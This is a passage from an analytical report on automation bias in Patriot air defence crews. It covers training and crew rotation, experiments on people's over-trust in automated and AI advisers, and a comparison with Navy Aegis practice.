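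ARI, an American policy group, proposes a minimum of five seconds for human review of lethal decisions that are not urgent. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need, and it would not apply to intercepting incoming weapons, where the weapon's speed and distance limit the time available. This distinction is sensible for work such as choosing bombing targets from a list, where any time pressure comes from orders. In air defence, however, the computer usually determines whether a track is an incoming weapon. Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the exemption would have applied to that shot even though it badly needed review.

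Commanders can also make it too hard to fire. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. He does not date the order, and by Riggs's account one battery was still free to fire the day after the loss. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get approval, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

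## Training and rotation of crews

A Patriot crew with 40 seconds to check a track can use that time only if they know what to look for, which they learn in training and from time at the console. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns found the training too limited, and Hawley's team added that operators rarely stayed in the job long enough to master it.

### Why automation demands more skill

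Patriot's developers expected automation to reduce the training that crews needed. Bainbridge (1983), who wrote mainly about process plants, had already pointed out that, ironically, more may depend on the human operator as a control system becomes more advanced, because the operator gets only the rare and hard cases.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) examines how automation affects training in air defence. People who run a manual system build up skill on the job, starting with simple tasks. An automated system does the simple tasks itself, so ordinary duty is poor preparation for taking over from it. Software that filters information can also hide the cues a beginner would learn from. A lieutenant who watches the system label a thousand tracks correctly learns that the labels are correct, but not which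 combination of speed, height and heading produced them.

The failures are also unfamiliar to crews, because trainers cannot simulate a software fault that nobody has discovered. When trainers learn of a fault, they tend to add it to the course as another routine, and trainees then prepare for that fault without expecting different ones.

Operators also need to know how the system classifies targets. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to tell operators how reliable the system was, why it made mistakes and in which situations. An officer who knew that a jet descending towards the battery could match the profile of an anti-radiation missile would have had a specific reason to hesitate before firing on the Tornado, and could still have trusted the computer on a ballistic missile. But the team doubted that even well-prepared operators could always tell in time when to trust the computer, and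 called for research on this.

### Drills and expertise

The Army's Patriot trainers taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way as they taught them to move a battery, through drill. Drill suits packing up a battery, driving it to a new site and setting it up again, because the steps and their order are always the same and crews get faster by repeating them. But in an air battle, each step depends on what the last one revealed, and several different sequences can lead to a good decision.

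The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training of Patriot crews for its "rote drills" and its neglect of high-level judgement. It concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The RAF board's finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained is consistent with this, because a crew can meet every requirement of a standard that is too low. The Army tested operators task by task, and Hawley and colleagues thought a trainee could pass every task and still be "clueless" about how to fight the air battle. Klein and Pierce coined the word "experiosclerosis" for the resulting confidence, in which crews who are good at the routines think they are experts.

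Expertise comes from deliberate practice, in which an instructor picks a scenario that exercises a particular skill, watches the trainee closely, and explains afterwards why each decision was good or bad. In the Patriot units that Hawley's team observed, much of the training was closer to free play, in which crews ran through a scenario with little supervision or useful feedback. After about three uses, trainees also recognised the scenarios and began responding from memory, which gives them no practice in identification if they remember which tracks are hostile.

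### What the training left out

The RAF board criticised the lack of practice on false alarms, which left a skill undeveloped and also rewarded crews for not checking. If every alarm in an exercise is a real missile, checking takes seconds and never changes the answer, so the crews who skip it get the best scores. The Army also favoured a "crawl, walk, run" method that protected trainees from making mistakes. A trainee who never shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft gets no chance to work out how such a mistake happens.

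Training on generic threats instead of Iraq's own weapons also left the crew less able to judge how likely an anti-radiation missile was. The Army was slow to close related gaps in its testing. Ten years after the loss of the Tornado, DOT&E's *Patriot*, the Pentagon testing office's report for fiscal year 2013, still listed a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target as not yet done. The office wanted the test to validate Patriot's models and simulations. It also repeated a request to test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

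Crews had little practice in disagreeing with the system. To get it, they need training scenarios in which the computer is wrong and they have enough evidence to find out. The Defense Science Board asked for "unbriefed surprises" of this sort. Hawley and colleagues warned against simply copying the events of 2003 into the simulator, because the next war would bring different ones. The scenarios must also include cases in which the computer looks wrong but is right. If every odd-looking track in training is a false alarm, crews will learn to hold fire whenever a track looks odd, even though some of those tracks will be missiles.

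Crew members can also keep quiet for social reasons. A private in the assistant's seat may see that a label makes no sense and say nothing to the lieutenant. Airlines deal with similar problems through crew resource management, which teaches crews to use everything that each member knows. Hawley's team recommended similar training for Patriot crews, but cautioned that it works only when crews train together for long enough, and that it can't make a good team out of poorly trained individuals.

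### Experiments with an aid that fails

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether practice with a faulty machine makes people less trusting. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. Two small side tasks took some of their attention.

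In an early experiment, a diagnostic aid gave some students false diagnoses during training, while a control group was only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often when the aid gave no diagnosis.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite kind of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. The 23 students in their analysis spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, and the experimenters warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and for the rest it caught all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault.

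| | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A general warning did little good, since four out of five students given only that overlooked the first fault the automation missed. That experience then taught them almost as much as training had taught the others. Patriot crews can learn the same lesson safely in a simulator, but if they wait for their first real failure, they may learn it from a shootdown.

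Training with missed faults did not make students any less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, an error of commission. Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that people learn to distrust only the particular function they have seen fail. Patriot crews would therefore need practice with wrong labels in particular, which were the problem in both shootdowns. An exercise in which the radar fails to detect an aircraft would probably not prepare them for a wrong label.

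The percentages come from very small groups; 18 per cent, for example, is two students out of eleven. The test also took place within hours of the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last until a deployment months later.

A larger experiment with 88 students gave more encouraging results for wrong diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, showed half of them one false diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses.

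Five of the eleven students who accepted the final diagnosis had looked at all the data they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in, and an instructor who only checks whether trainees open the right page would pass them.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Training can still reduce it, and a fall from nine students to two would be well worth having in an air defence unit. But these students could always verify a diagnosis by looking at the right data. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, and practice with false labels could not have given it to them.

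### How long the job takes to learn

Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. They equate this with two years of full-time effort, though that would require about 48 hours a week without a holiday. Other researchers they cite put the figure at 10,000 hours, depending on what counts as an expert. Hawley and colleagues also compared the Army's preparation times with those for two similar jobs.

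| Job | Time to full qualification | How people prepare |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | A course of about four months, then as little as four months in a unit |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Alternating courses and unit service, starting as an assistant |
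| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy with two instructors per student, then two to three years as an apprentice |

Eight months is a third of the two-year minimum. The gap between the American and Israeli figures probably exaggerates the difference in Patriot training, because the Israeli total includes an officers' basic course and a period as a squad leader, while the American one starts with Patriot training. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the Israelis had found the right length, and they offered no evidence that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. But the Israeli system differs in ways that matter for over-trust. Israeli operators train only on the air battle and leave maintenance to others, and a newly qualified officer spends a year in the unit before joining a crew that responds to real alerts.

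### Crews that keep changing

Even a good course cannot produce skilled crews if people leave soon after they learn the job. Frequent moves help to explain why Hawley found inexperienced people in key seats. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Patriot units as "very turbulent places". Some of the turnover came from two wars drawing on the same soldiers and from routine arrivals and departures, but a considerable part came from the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. Hawley estimated that an operator needs several years of full-time effort just to reach journeyman level, or competence to work without supervision. The personnel system made it hard to keep anyone in one position for that long.

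New operators depend on the computer's label for a track because they know too little to dispute it. Turnover also removes the people who could teach them. Experienced operators know from practice which kinds of track tend to be mislabelled, and if the organisation's manuals omit this, some of that knowledge is lost when those operators leave.

The testing office, DOT&E, saw the effect in a trial of new Patriot software that ran from May 2012 to January 2013. Before the trial, the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. This was sensible, since those units needed skilled people most, but it shifted the shortage of experience to the test unit. DOT&E reported that the unit was left with many inexperienced users and large differences in skill. It judged that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", and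 noted that the same had been true in the trials of the two previous software versions, the first in 2006.

No public record shows how long the operators involved in the two shootdowns had been in their posts, so it is uncertain how much inexperience contributed. The general effect of turnover is easier to estimate.

#### An illustrative model

Suppose that everyone arrives as a novice, becomes proficient after *L* months and leaves after *T* months. If arrivals are evenly spaced, the proficient share of the unit at any moment is the share of each person's stay that comes after the learning period:

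**proficient share = (*T* − *L*) ÷ *T* = 1 − *L*/*T***

The formula holds when *T* is at least as long as *L*. If *T* is shorter, everyone leaves before becoming proficient. The table assumes a learning time of 18 months and two decision-makers paired at random, such as a tactical control officer and an assistant.

| Time in post (*T*) | Proficient share | Both proficient | At least one proficient |
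|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 months | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| 36 months | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 48 months | 62.5% | 39% | 86% |

Doubling the time in post from two years to four makes it more than six times as likely that both people are proficient. Whether a battery needs both to be proficient depends on how the crew work together. If either person can stop a doubtful shot by speaking up, the last column matters more. If the assistant just follows the officer's orders, only the officer's skill counts.

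These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Eighteen months to become proficient is also optimistic by Hawley's standard. If learning takes two years and people leave after two years, the proficient share is zero. The model leaves out the skills people bring from earlier postings and the gradual growth of skill. Commanders can do better than chance by pairing a veteran with a newcomer or saving their best crew for the most dangerous hours. They can do worse if a whole crew arrives together, because nobody in the shelter is then proficient for the first eighteen months.

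Only the ratio of *L* to *T* matters, so halving the learning time to nine months has the same effect as doubling the stay to four years. Better training could make up for some rotation if the unit has enough skilled people to teach. Rotation makes such people harder to keep, because a unit that loses its best operators also loses its instructors, and newcomers then take longer to learn.

### The pressure of 2026

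The war with Iran has greatly increased the demands on American air defence crews. In August 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* called the war the largest air and missile defence fight in the nation's history. Task & Purpose's *The Army is creating a new job for air defense soldiers* describes air defence soldiers as among the most frequently deployed in the Army.

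Crews are also gaining far more combat experience than their predecessors had. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, that the United States fired between 1,050 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the conflict. Even at two or more interceptors per target, that probably means hundreds of engagements, compared with eleven in 2003. Most of that experience will have come from attacks in which an alarm usually meant a real weapon, so it teaches crews little about spotting a mislabelled friendly aircraft and may make them quicker to fire when they return to crowded skies.

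The Army's main staffing change is a new speciality, 14W, for soldiers who both operate and maintain Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Military Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) describes the change as a merger of the existing operator and maintainer jobs, and reports that the Army hoped to recruit about 300 soldiers before the official launch on 1 October. But Colonel Angela Chipman of the Army's personnel staff told Task & Purpose that both old jobs would remain for the foreseeable future, at slightly reduced size, because deep knowledge of one piece of equipment is sometimes useful.

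More versatile soldiers should make it easier to fill gaps without moving specialists around, but the plan seems likely to weaken operators' skill at the console. Hawley's team had complained that maintenance took up more than half of the old operators' course, and the Army's announcement of the new job lists only technical work such as troubleshooting, repair and inspection. Unless the Army lengthens the training, adding a second weapon system will leave even less time to learn how either one misclassifies aircraft. Neither article says how long the new course is or how long operators stay in post, so it is unclear whether crews have more time to become proficient than they did in 2003.

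### The case for moving people on

The Army rotates its people partly because future commanders need to know more than one job. An officer who spent ten years in a Patriot shelter would be poorly prepared to run a brigade. Longer postings could also exhaust people who already deploy more than most, and some would leave the Army, taking their skill with them.

Army aviation avoids part of this conflict. Its warrant officers fly throughout their careers and have high status as experts, while commissioned officers move on to staff work and command. Hawley and colleagues proposed treating air defence operators similarly. Some warrant officers already serve as tactical control officers in Patriot units, so the change would build on existing practice.

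Newcomers may also question habits that veterans no longer notice. This is a reasonable argument for bringing in some new people, but it does not justify a crew of mostly novices. A person has to know how the system produces its labels to notice that one is wrong, and novices have not yet learned this.

Long service could make complacency worse, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not cure it. Reichenbach and colleagues tested for such an effect by showing some students five correct diagnoses before the critical failure and others twenty. The longer run of success raised trust but did not make students significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. However, the longest run lasted only two hours, so the result is weak evidence about operators in their fourth year.

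In that study, people's experiences with the aid mattered more than how long they had used it, and one early failure made students more careful for the rest of the session. A long-serving operator has more chances to see such failures, but can learn from them only if someone points them out. On a quiet peacetime watch nobody fires, so a wrong label may disappear from the screen without anyone finding out. Longer postings would therefore need regular practice with false labels and tests that experienced operators can fail. Israeli Patriot operators take periodic practical exams after they qualify, and anyone who fails is automatically taken off alert duty.

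## What experiments measure about over-trust

Every American crew in 2003 came from the same system of training, so researchers cannot use the events of that year to separate an operator's own habits from those the Army taught. Experimenters can come closer to separating them by deciding in advance when the machine will be wrong and giving the same wrong advice to hundreds of people.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

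Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

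People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two options, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. They therefore gave way in up to 46 per cent of disagreements. The AI was not generally more persuasive than the human adviser. It was more persuasive when the advisers were still in testing, but less persuasive when they were well tested.

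Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest combined score, rose to 25 per cent in the middle range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

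That curve is an unreliable guide to training operators. It includes switches made after both right and wrong advice, so the drop from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that people made fewer mistakes or that they rejected more good advice. The top of the scale also represents only 25 respondents, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly. A person can also know a lot about AI in general without knowing which tracks a particular radar mislabels.

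The task was also very hard. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than chance, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". Participants with perfect practice scores switched after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice picture wrong.

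### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of their rounds with AI advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent of theirs.

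Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. These figures still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer, whom wrong advice could not mislead. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice (77 per cent for cadets, 52 per cent for the public), cadets gave up a right answer about 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent.

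Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, but the description didn't significantly change how often members of the public switched. Neither group treated AI and human advisers significantly differently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The study did not assign some cadets to receive the training and others to go without it. West Point also selects its students, 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and the cadets took it three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common.

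The result counts against the idea that military life makes people too trusting from the start. But unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, these cadets had not yet served in a unit that told them to trust its system.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people act as drone operators and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, eight pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture was then shown again without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

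In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which a robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, they did so in 67 per cent. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72 per cent for first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

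The advice was worthless, so any reliance on it was more than it deserved. But participants had almost no means of discovering this, because nobody told them whether their answers were right and the symbol never came back. Their one clue was how often the robot disagreed. If a person is right with probability *a* and the robot with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in this share of rounds:

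***a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r***

A person who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a perfect robot in 28 per cent of rounds and with a random one in 50 per cent. Over 12 rounds that is about three disagreements compared with six, a difference the person could easily attribute to chance. For someone who is only guessing, *a* is 0.5 and the formula gives 50 per cent however good the robot is, so they cannot learn anything from the disagreements.

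The experiment therefore measures how readily people defer when they are unsure, and is less informative about whether they neglect evidence they could have checked. The participants were more like the people who fired on the Tornado, who had little information beyond the computer's label, than like an officer who leaves a page of flight data unopened. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

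*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human assistants. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with one or the other. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

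The question had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not an error. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a true difference of 25 percentage points between robot and human. Still, the result agrees with the two aircraft surveys, in which people deferred to human advisers about as readily as to machines. A Patriot crew might therefore over-trust a voice from battalion as easily as a symbol on the screen. This also makes automation bias harder to diagnose by comparing responses to human and machine warnings, since people who defer too readily may defer to both.

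### Following the aid against the instruments

Students in an older set of experiments had much better evidence to check. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters said that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

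The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they put it at about 81 and 82 per cent. They followed it anyway, perhaps because the joystick kept them busy and checking took effort. A commander who asks crews whether they trust their system may therefore learn little about what they will do. The same caution applies to surveys of soldiers' attitudes, such as those by Lushenko that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite. Some military respondents in those surveys trusted AI in principle but held conservative views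 on how to use and oversee it.

The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the total could easily miss the new kind of error that came with the aid.

The students in Skitka's experiment over-relied on a machine within an afternoon, with no doctrine, no famous victory behind them and no commander pressing them to shoot. Over-trust can therefore develop without a military organisation. The organisational explanation of Patriot has to be the narrower one that the Army strengthened a common tendency and failed to guard against it.

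### Why a second person may not help

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs (Skitka et al., 2000, *Automation bias and errors*). In each pair, a pilot handled the controls while a co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems meant to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

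Suppose one person accepts a wrong instruction with probability *q*. If two people check independently and either can stop it, the instruction gets through only when both accept it, with probability *q*². At the observed rate of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions, *q* is about 0.54 and *q*² about 0.29, so a pair should have followed only about 1.8 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement that large would very probably have shown up, though a small one might not have.

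People who share a screen and a workload tend to miss the same things. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the instruction is

***q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)**

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would follow about 2.5 of the six wrong instructions. With a correlation of 1, they would follow 3.25, the same number as one person alone.

Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, can reduce the benefit further. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. In the crew study, the multiplication problems may have had a similar effect by making the co-pilot look elsewhere.

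Even an attentive second person adds little if both people rely on the same label. Suppose the computer has marked a friendly jet as a missile, and the officer asks the assistant, who reads the symbol and says "missile". The assistant would be equally likely to say this about a real missile, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the officer's odds unchanged. Suppose the officer instead asks a unit with a different kind of sensor, which confirms 90 per cent of real missiles but only 10 per cent of mislabelled jets. Its confirmation multiplies the odds of a missile by nine.

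The two people in a Patriot shelter can still usefully check each other if they examine different evidence. One could study the flight history while the other compares the track with friendly routes or calls battalion. If both watch the same queue of targets, the second person mostly helps with the workload rather than checking the first person's judgment.

The crew study also tested whether telling people to verify the aid's instructions reduces errors. Some participants were told that they *could* verify them, and others that they *must*. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. A third group received the order and an explanation of the two ways people over-rely on automation. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for those told only that they could check, but they overlooked just as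 many unannounced events. A manual that requires crews to check may therefore achieve little unless they understand what they are checking for.

### Accountability

In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors on unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and on wrong instructions (0.66). Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military decision aids could similarly erode accountability if they weaken a user's sense of moral responsibility.

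Several experiments support holding people accountable as a way to reduce over-trust. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The experiment closest to a military task is in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

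Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *Automation bias*, where imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, but this is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. Imposing accountability may also have had little effect because professional pilots already feel strongly responsible. Either way, a commander can more easily impose scrutiny than make people feel responsible.

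Over-trust also depends heavily on what operators are held accountable for. Accountability for accuracy gives them a reason to check again, while accountability for speed discourages it. An air defence unit that grades its crews on reaction time, and never on the friendly aircraft they shoot down in the simulator, is holding them accountable for the wrong thing. Scrutinising their speed more closely would probably increase over-trust.

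### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is a form of under-trust in which people reject good advice from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that it was far more common than automation bias in their experiment, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

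That conclusion is doubtful, because the figures seem to count agreement as rejection. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice would have been right in about half of them, or 258. The reported 44.4 per cent is 229 rounds. If those were all rejections, cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. It is much more likely that they had usually given the right answer already and kept it. A fair measure would include only rounds in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right.

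Other evidence for aversion is sounder. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla review research that found people penalise an algorithm more heavily than a human adviser for the same imperfection. They hypothesise that accountability makes this worse by drawing attention to the algorithm's flaws. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) studied pairs in which one person worked with an automated system and the other watched. They warn that people may interfere too much with a system that is better than they are, and that observers may blame a user who was right to trust it. An officer who expects such blame has a reason to overrule the computer even when it is probably correct.

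Several conditions seem to push people one way or the other.

| Condition | Favours acceptance | Favours rejection | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own answer | Low | High | Horowitz and Kahn; Holbrook and colleagues |
| What people hear about the system's testing | It was extensive | It is still going on | Horowitz and Kahn; the West Point cadets |
| General background in AI | Some | Very little or a great deal | Horowitz and Kahn |
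| View of the machine's ability | Intelligent and good at the task | Poor at the task | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Sense of who is responsible | The machine | The operator | Skitka |

An army influences most of these conditions through what it tells crews about test results, how much practice it gives them at identifying tracks without help, and how it treats them after each kind of mistake. Before 2003 the US Army gave its crews a reassuring account of Patriot and little practice at spotting false alarms, a combination that favours accepting the system's classifications. A harsh reprimand after a shootdown could push the next crew towards rejecting them, but neither tendency would make crews better at telling a missile from a jet.

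### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments faced no real danger. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might make them fire sooner to protect themselves, so the measured error rates could be too high or too low.

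As in Parasuraman's reliability experiments, the machines were wrong much more often than a fielded weapon would be. Holbrook's robot gave random answers, and Skitka's aid made a dozen mistakes in little more than an hour. The aircraft surveys could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

Most importantly for the organisational explanation, the experimenters mainly varied the advice, the adviser or the kind of person receiving it. Skitka's order to verify the advice and the accountability experiments come closest to varying how an organisation runs its crews. In a thesis on accountability, however, Wilkins found surprisingly little research involving automation. None of these experiments varied how long people had been in their posts or what their commanders rewarded over months of service.

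Long service might have effects that a single session cannot reveal. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the experimenters took the advice away. They seem to have learned the AI's faulty rule. If something similar happens in a battery where newcomers learn to identify aircraft from the computer's labels, the people expected to catch the computer's errors may make the same ones.

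Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. They propose testing this with teams in a laboratory. Experimenters could give two sets of crews the same tracks and false labels, tell one set to engage early and the other to query first, and count the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles let through. Testing the effect of rotation would take longer, because some crews would have to stay together for years while others changed members.

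## Navy practice and shootdowns with other causes

The US Army and Navy provide a rough natural experiment on whether organisation affects how often crews shoot down friendly aircraft. Both operate large air defence systems that can fire on their own, and each service has its own rules, crews and training. The Navy's system is Aegis, which controls the radar and missiles of its cruisers and destroyers. If the Army's organisation caused the over-trust among its Patriot crews, Aegis crews should show less of it.

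### Similar machines, different habits

Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot and Aegis function by function and found them very similar. Both let operators identify tracks by hand or leave that to the computer, and each has its own versions of the semi-automatic and automatic firing modes.

Aegis splits automatic identification into three settings that a crew can switch on separately. One sends IFF queries to aircraft within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and the third removes tracks from the display if they look like clutter, such as weather. Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. With separate settings, a Navy captain can automate the queries, which do little harm if they go wrong, and leave people to judge identity. The clutter setting is risky because nobody can check a track that has disappeared from the screen.

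Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour the computer's. Most of the differences they describe could also have other explanations.

| | Army (Patriot) | Navy (Aegis) | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who judge a track | An officer and an assistant, with help from battalion if the link works | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors | A cruiser has far more people and space than a shelter on a truck |
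| Identification by hand | Available, but the Army preferred the automatic setting | Sailors can do it even when the system is in an automatic mode | A large crew can spare people for it |
| Doctrine | The 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine prefer users' decisions | By 2002 Patriot's main job was stopping ballistic missiles, which leave little time |
| Training | Drills, and instruction to trust the system | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment may malfunction and called training "a never-ending process" | The manual came out after the Navy had shot down an airliner |

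Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, to show that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still fail. But the manual they quote as evidence of that scepticism appeared three years later, which weakens their argument. It cannot show what the Navy had taught the crew, and its warnings may have been a response to the shootdown.

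The manual is also less cautious than it first appears. When an aircraft does not answer an IFF query, the manual advises sending as many friendly aircraft as possible to investigate, which a Patriot battery cannot do. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who follows this advice fires despite knowing that silence is weak evidence. Under time pressure, the result is much the same as in a Patriot shelter, where a missing reply also counted against the aircraft.

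The Navy's general reputation for safety is another reason to expect better of its crews, but a weak one. Researchers first studied "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with very few accidents, on aircraft carriers. They credit such organisations with deferring to experienced people of any rank and learning from small failures. Ding objects in *Machine Failing* that many of these studies cover operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. A carrier crew's skill at landing aircraft is therefore poor evidence of how well a cruiser's crew will identify an aircraft during an attack. The Navy also has not always been careful about automation. After the USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy's own review found that designers tended to add automation without considering operators who had trained on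 older equipment.

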